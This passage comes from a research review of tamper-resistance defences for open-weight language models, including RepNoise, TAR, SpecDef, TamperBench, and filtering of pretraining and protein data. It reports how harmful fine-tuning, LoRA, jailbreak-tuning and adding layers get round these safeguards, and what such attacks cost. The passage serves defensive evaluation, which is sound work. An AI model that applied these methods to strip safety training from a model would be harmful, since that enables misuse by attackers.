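The TAR check is less conclusive than the RepNoise one. The developers drew the retain set from biology-related text and used a language model to remove passages on cell biology, so some useful material may have remained. But under some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on biology text also restored the model's scores on chemistry and cybersecurity. A biology dataset is unlikely to teach a model about computer attacks, so the model had probably kept that knowledge too.

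Not all harmless training has this effect, as the TAR team's test with economics texts showed. One failed recovery shows very little, so a developer who wants to claim that a harmful behaviour has been removed needs to try several unrelated datasets and training schedules. The RepNoise result also suggests caution about evidence from inside a model. Less information about harm could be read from the activations, but enough remained for the behaviour to return.

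### Average results and worst cases

The first TAR paper reported tests against 28 "adversaries" and gave the average result in its main table. Qi et al. object that these were mostly variations on one attack, because 20 of them fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, which both teams found could defeat TAR.

An invented example shows what averaging does here. Suppose that 26 attacks leave accuracy at 27% and two reach 65%. The mean is

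(26 × 27 + 2 × 65) / 28 ≈ 29.7%

The mean accuracy across attacks looks close to the 25% expected from guessing, but an attacker who picks either of the two successful attacks gets 65%. Adding ten more failed attacks would lower the mean further without making the model any safer.

The average would be useful if attackers chose among the 28 methods at random, or for estimating how often ordinary users remove a safeguard by accident. But both defences were meant to stop any attacker within the stated limits, a worst-case goal that Qi et al. distinguish from average-case performance.

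### The TAR team's reply

Tamirisa and colleagues investigated the findings and published corrections in the final version of their paper. They had found two errors.

The first problem was that a supposedly harmless collection of instructions and answers in the retain data contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so TAR's training had been preserving some of the knowledge it was meant to block. The team cleaned the data and retrained the models, which removed the weakness to a different question format.

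The second error explains why new seeds made such a difference. A Hugging Face data-loading component had overridden the team's random seeds with a default. As a result, the test attacks used only data orders that had already occurred in the simulated attacks during training. Once the team fixed this, they too found that results at 1,000 steps varied from run to run.

The first version of the TAR paper reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The final version then narrowed the claim to consistent resistance across data orders for 500 steps, under nearly all the attacks tested. The average biosecurity accuracy after attack rose from 31.3% in the first version to 35.2% in the final one.

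The reply deals with the question format and convincingly explains the seed problem, but it leaves the other criticisms largely unanswered. The headline figure is still an average across 26 attacks, two of which now use LoRA, although the paper also reports the result of each attack. None of the 26 uses the schedule that stabilised training for Qi et al. The reply also doesn't address the nonsense answers to harmless biology questions or the collapse in mathematics performance.

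The 500-step limit is a weakness because the attacker decides when to stop. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of stopping point with six other defences, including two designed, like SEAM, to make a model collapse under attack. They applied each defence to four open-weight models and fine-tuned the defended models on harmful data at three learning rates, a total of 72 runs. Every model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

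There were exceptions to this pattern. A defence called VAA kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most of these defences delay harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. After the longest attack that Nguyen and colleagues ran, models defended with RepNoise, TAR and BECON gave harmful answers to between 52% and 56% of the test questions, which supports this conclusion.

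### What a claim of durability should state

Qi et al. ask developers to say which changes to the model a defence should survive, and to test it thoroughly within those limits. Thorough testing means using well-tested attack code, repeating attacks with different seeds and reporting the worst result. It also includes designing attacks against the particular defence, as Qi et al. did after studying TAR's loss curves. Developers who claim that a defence covers all fine-tuning have to test it against a wide range of data, schedules and methods, including LoRA. If it fails some of these tests, they should narrow the claim.

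They also want evaluators to check a broad set of abilities and safety behaviours, and to avoid the word "unlearning" until a model has passed tests with other question formats and unrelated training data. Shared tests would make results easier to compare, and *TamperBench* (2026) later provided a common toolkit for this.

They use the rating system for safes as their model for an honest claim. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time. A similar rating for TAR's biosecurity model could cover 500 steps of fine-tuning, but it would have to exclude LoRA, unfamiliar learning rates and several other attacks that succeeded within that limit.

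Qi et al. accept that a limited defence can still be useful. RepNoise and TAR may make some attacks harder, and later versions may be more durable. A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker could still keep ordinary users from accidentally removing a model's safety training when they fine-tune it on harmless data.

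## Common benchmarks, and filtering the training data instead

Developers usually test their own defences with their own choice of attacks, data and scores, so their results are hard to compare. In February 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, FAR.AI and other institutions released *TamperBench*, a toolkit that tests every model with the same attacks. They found no defence that reliably keeps a model refusing harmful requests. Other groups filter dangerous material out of the training text so the model never learns it. Filtering has proved harder to undo, but in the models tested so far, an attacker who has the missing data can train the model to gain the missing ability for less than $100 of computing.

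### TamperBench: 21 models and nine attacks

The team tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, using nine attacks. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had defended, including a TAR model. Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an ordinary user might, to see how far safeguards erode by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful data in different ways. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs.

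For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, about 7,500 trials in all. The team kept the most harmful result for each pairing, in line with Qi et al.'s advice to report the worst case.

Harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, an automated grader that rates a model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. An answer scores high only if it complies and is specific and convincing, so a model that agrees to help but then rambles scores low.

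An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its earlier score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge exam. Without this limit, the search tends to pick broken models. For example, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, so it would have been little help to anyone planning harm.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack pushed harmfulness above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt, was most often the strongest attack. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.81 for plain LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, so attackers gain little from the more elaborate method. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller set of trials. LoRA fine-tuning brought the 70-billion-parameter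 version of Llama 3 to 0.93 and the eight-billion version to 0.83.

The TAR model's worst case was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format account for 8 percentage points of that loss, and wrong answers account for the rest. Since the 90% rule uses each model's own starting score, an attack on TAR can count as successful even if the resulting model is far less capable than a tampered version of ordinary Llama.

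The team also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models, using the original papers' settings. On two of the models, four defences left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Another two severely damaged the Llama models' general capabilities, with MMLU-Pro scores of 0.07 to 0.09, and average harmfulness under attack was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

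Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, such as customers of a fine-tuning service who slip some harmful examples into their data. The team therefore tried a short attack in which only 2% of the data was harmful, and searched for the best settings for two of the defences. One was Booster, which trains a model to reduce how much the attacker gains from each step of harmful fine-tuning. With its best settings, Booster cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with either defence, whether or not its settings had been tuned. Booster may therefore be useful to a company that controls the fine-tuning, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

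These experiments measure only whether a model still refuses. They don't test defences that try to remove knowledge, so they neither confirm nor contradict the results for TAR's biosecurity model. They also focus on fine-tuning, and defences built to withstand fine-tuning can fail, as SEAM did, against tampering that needs no training.

### What theory says about slowing an attacker

Many defences aim to slow harmful fine-tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worked out how much such defences can slow it. Domenic Rosati had earlier led the work on RepNoise.

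They start from a standard result in optimisation. Where the loss curves sharply, training has to take small steps, because a large one overshoots. Let L be a bound on the curvature, d the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε the error the attacker will accept. The best method that uses only gradients is then guaranteed to get there in about

√(2Ld² / ε) steps

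Quadrupling the curvature doubles this number. The formula applies to convex (bowl-shaped) losses. For other smooth losses, the corresponding bound for ordinary gradient descent grows with the square of L.

A defender could try to increase d instead, but fine-tuning usually ends close to where it began. Rosati and colleagues therefore increase L, with a method called SpecDef. It picks a few weight matrices and multiplies their largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in particular directions. It then adds layers that cancel the extra stretching, so the model's answers stay nearly the same. But the loss now curves so sharply that fine-tuning steps of a useful size wreck the model. They tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone biosecurity unlearning. With a multiplier of 10,000, attempts to restore the knowledge made the model collapse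 in every run, at all five learning rates.

The same paper proves that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it. Suppose a network has n layers and its largest singular value is M. By adding at most (k − 1) × n layers, the attacker can reduce that value to the k-th root of M without changing what the network computes. If M is 10,000, doubling the number of layers reduces it to 100, and quadrupling them reduces it to 10. The defender can make M ten times larger with almost no effort, but the attacker needs only a fixed number of extra layers for each tenfold increase to bring the value down to the same level.

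Another theorem extends this beyond SpecDef. It assumes the inputs are bounded and the functions between layers do not amplify signals much. Under those conditions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit, so any defence that works by raising it is vulnerable to the same attack. The proofs cover simple feed-forward networks, and extending them to the transformers behind today's language models requires further assumptions.

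This does not prove that tamper resistance is impossible. The attacker needs expertise and enough computing power for a larger model, and slower training could still prevent accidental damage. But Rosati and colleagues conclude that protecting against capable attackers will require something other than slowing them down. Filtering the training data is one candidate, because an attacker must then obtain the missing material and spend time training on it.

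### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

In August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and AISI published *Deep Ignorance*, which tests whether never teaching a model dangerous knowledge is a more durable safeguard than making the model unlearn it later.

Their filter starts with a list of terms that a language model extracted from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biosecurity forget set. A text search sets aside every document containing at least two of these terms, which came to about 8% of the pretraining data. The strong version of the filter discards all of these documents. A weaker version also discards them for most of the training, but in the final phase it uses a small classifier to keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

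The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. For testing, they left out the WMDP questions that are easy to guess, and also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without being given the alternatives. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than one protected by circuit breaking, another name for Representation Rerouting. The team saw no loss of general ability from filtering.

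The main attack was fine-tuning on the biosecurity forget set itself, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models also did well on the check that RepNoise had failed. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. This is good evidence that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge.

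Rosati and colleagues got a much lower figure when they attacked the model with the strong filter in an outside test. At the highest of their five learning rates, it passed 60% on the biosecurity questions after about 126 steps. It still lasted longer than TAR, which held out for about 66 steps under the same conditions, and ordinary Llama, which held out for 10. At the next learning rate down, the filtered model had reached only 48% when the test ended after 510 steps.

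The two findings are hard to compare directly because Rosati and colleagues used the standard WMDP questions, including those that a model can guess. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scored only about 50% on these before any attack, so an attack that takes the filtered model past 60% does more than restore what the filter removed. It may also have taught the model how to handle this kind of question. Even so, the large difference between two neighbouring learning rates is a reason not to treat 10,000 steps as a guarantee.

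Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information given in its prompt. The *Deep Ignorance* team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held once the attacker also fine-tuned the model. The team notes that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, which limits how much the model helps. This limit matters less if a model can find and combine many papers faster than a novice could. Casper and colleagues expected a model with knowledge of a field to search it better than a model without that knowledge, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

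Filtering also does not seem to work for general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this is because expert facts come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or compliant. A filtered model would therefore still need refusal training, which has the weaknesses that *TamperBench* exposed.

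Other developers have had mixed results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The filtering reduced the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% and preserved its useful abilities. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another fails.

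### Protein models: selective, but cheap to undo

Filtering can be tested more cleanly on protein data, because public databases label each protein with the organism it comes from. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from text. Scientists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but the models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports a study in which AISI and several partners trained models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

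In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins, as intended, and left it about the same for other proteins. The effect grew with model size. Without filtering, the correlation for viral proteins was 0.196 higher in the largest model than in the smallest, but with filtering it was only 0.071 higher. For non-viral proteins, the difference was about 0.23 either way.

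The protection was uneven, however. Most of the drop came from the retrovirus family, which the unfiltered models had learned best. For several other families, it was unclear whether filtering affected predictions about mutations. Filtering can only take away what a model would otherwise have learned, and even the unfiltered models were not very good at viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their training data. This restored almost all of the lost performance at every size. The three-billion-parameter model needed 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, to match the unfiltered version at predicting hidden parts of viral sequences, which cost $47 to $79. At the same hourly rate, the cost was about $14 for the model with 650 million parameters and about $1 for the one with 150 million. The researchers think the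 cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, but they trained only one model for each size and filter, and none above three billion parameters.

Data from outside the filtered domain also helped. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation for viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it stood before any fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filter still made some difference. The result is less encouraging than the Wikipedia test in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because measurements of other proteins are much closer to the missing subject than encyclopedia articles are to virology.

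AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, also found that fine-tuning could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases.

Computing costs are similar in the protein and *Deep Ignorance* tests. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has a suitable dataset. The two cases may differ in how hard that dataset is to get. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, though the $79 leaves out the work of finding them. For text, the *Deep Ignorance* team notes that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and expects truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.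 Nobody has measured how good such a dataset would need to be, so it is unclear how much this would hinder an attacker. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that protecting biological models may require controlling access to the models or the data. Their results give some support to controlling data, because models that had not seen a viral family did not easily learn it from other families.

### What developers claim and report

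According to Casper and colleagues, defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When outsiders test the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the difference in units, since each step usually processes a batch of examples. With 16 examples per batch, 10,000 examples make only 625 steps. But TAR's developers also counted in steps, and they still had to narrow their claim after Qi et al. re-tested the defence.

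The cost estimates for attacks on *Deep Ignorance* and the protein models support Casper and colleagues' figure of tens of dollars for a long attack. The two attacks took about 10 to 20 hours on a single chip, rather than the minutes Casper and colleagues suggest, but that is still a small obstacle for anyone with the skill and the data.

Few developers say whether they test their models against tampering. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned removing harmful training data, some in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published tests of what happens when someone fine-tunes the model for harm. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't check safeguards that aren't described.

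In a study from August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss maliciously before release and measured what the resulting model could do, rather than trying to show that a safeguard would hold. If a model is not dangerous even without its safeguards, their durability matters much less. This approach can justify releasing a model only while its abilities stay below the level of concern, and it depends on the developer's attack being at least as good as anything outsiders will try later. *Deep Ignorance* likewise says that its own tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.
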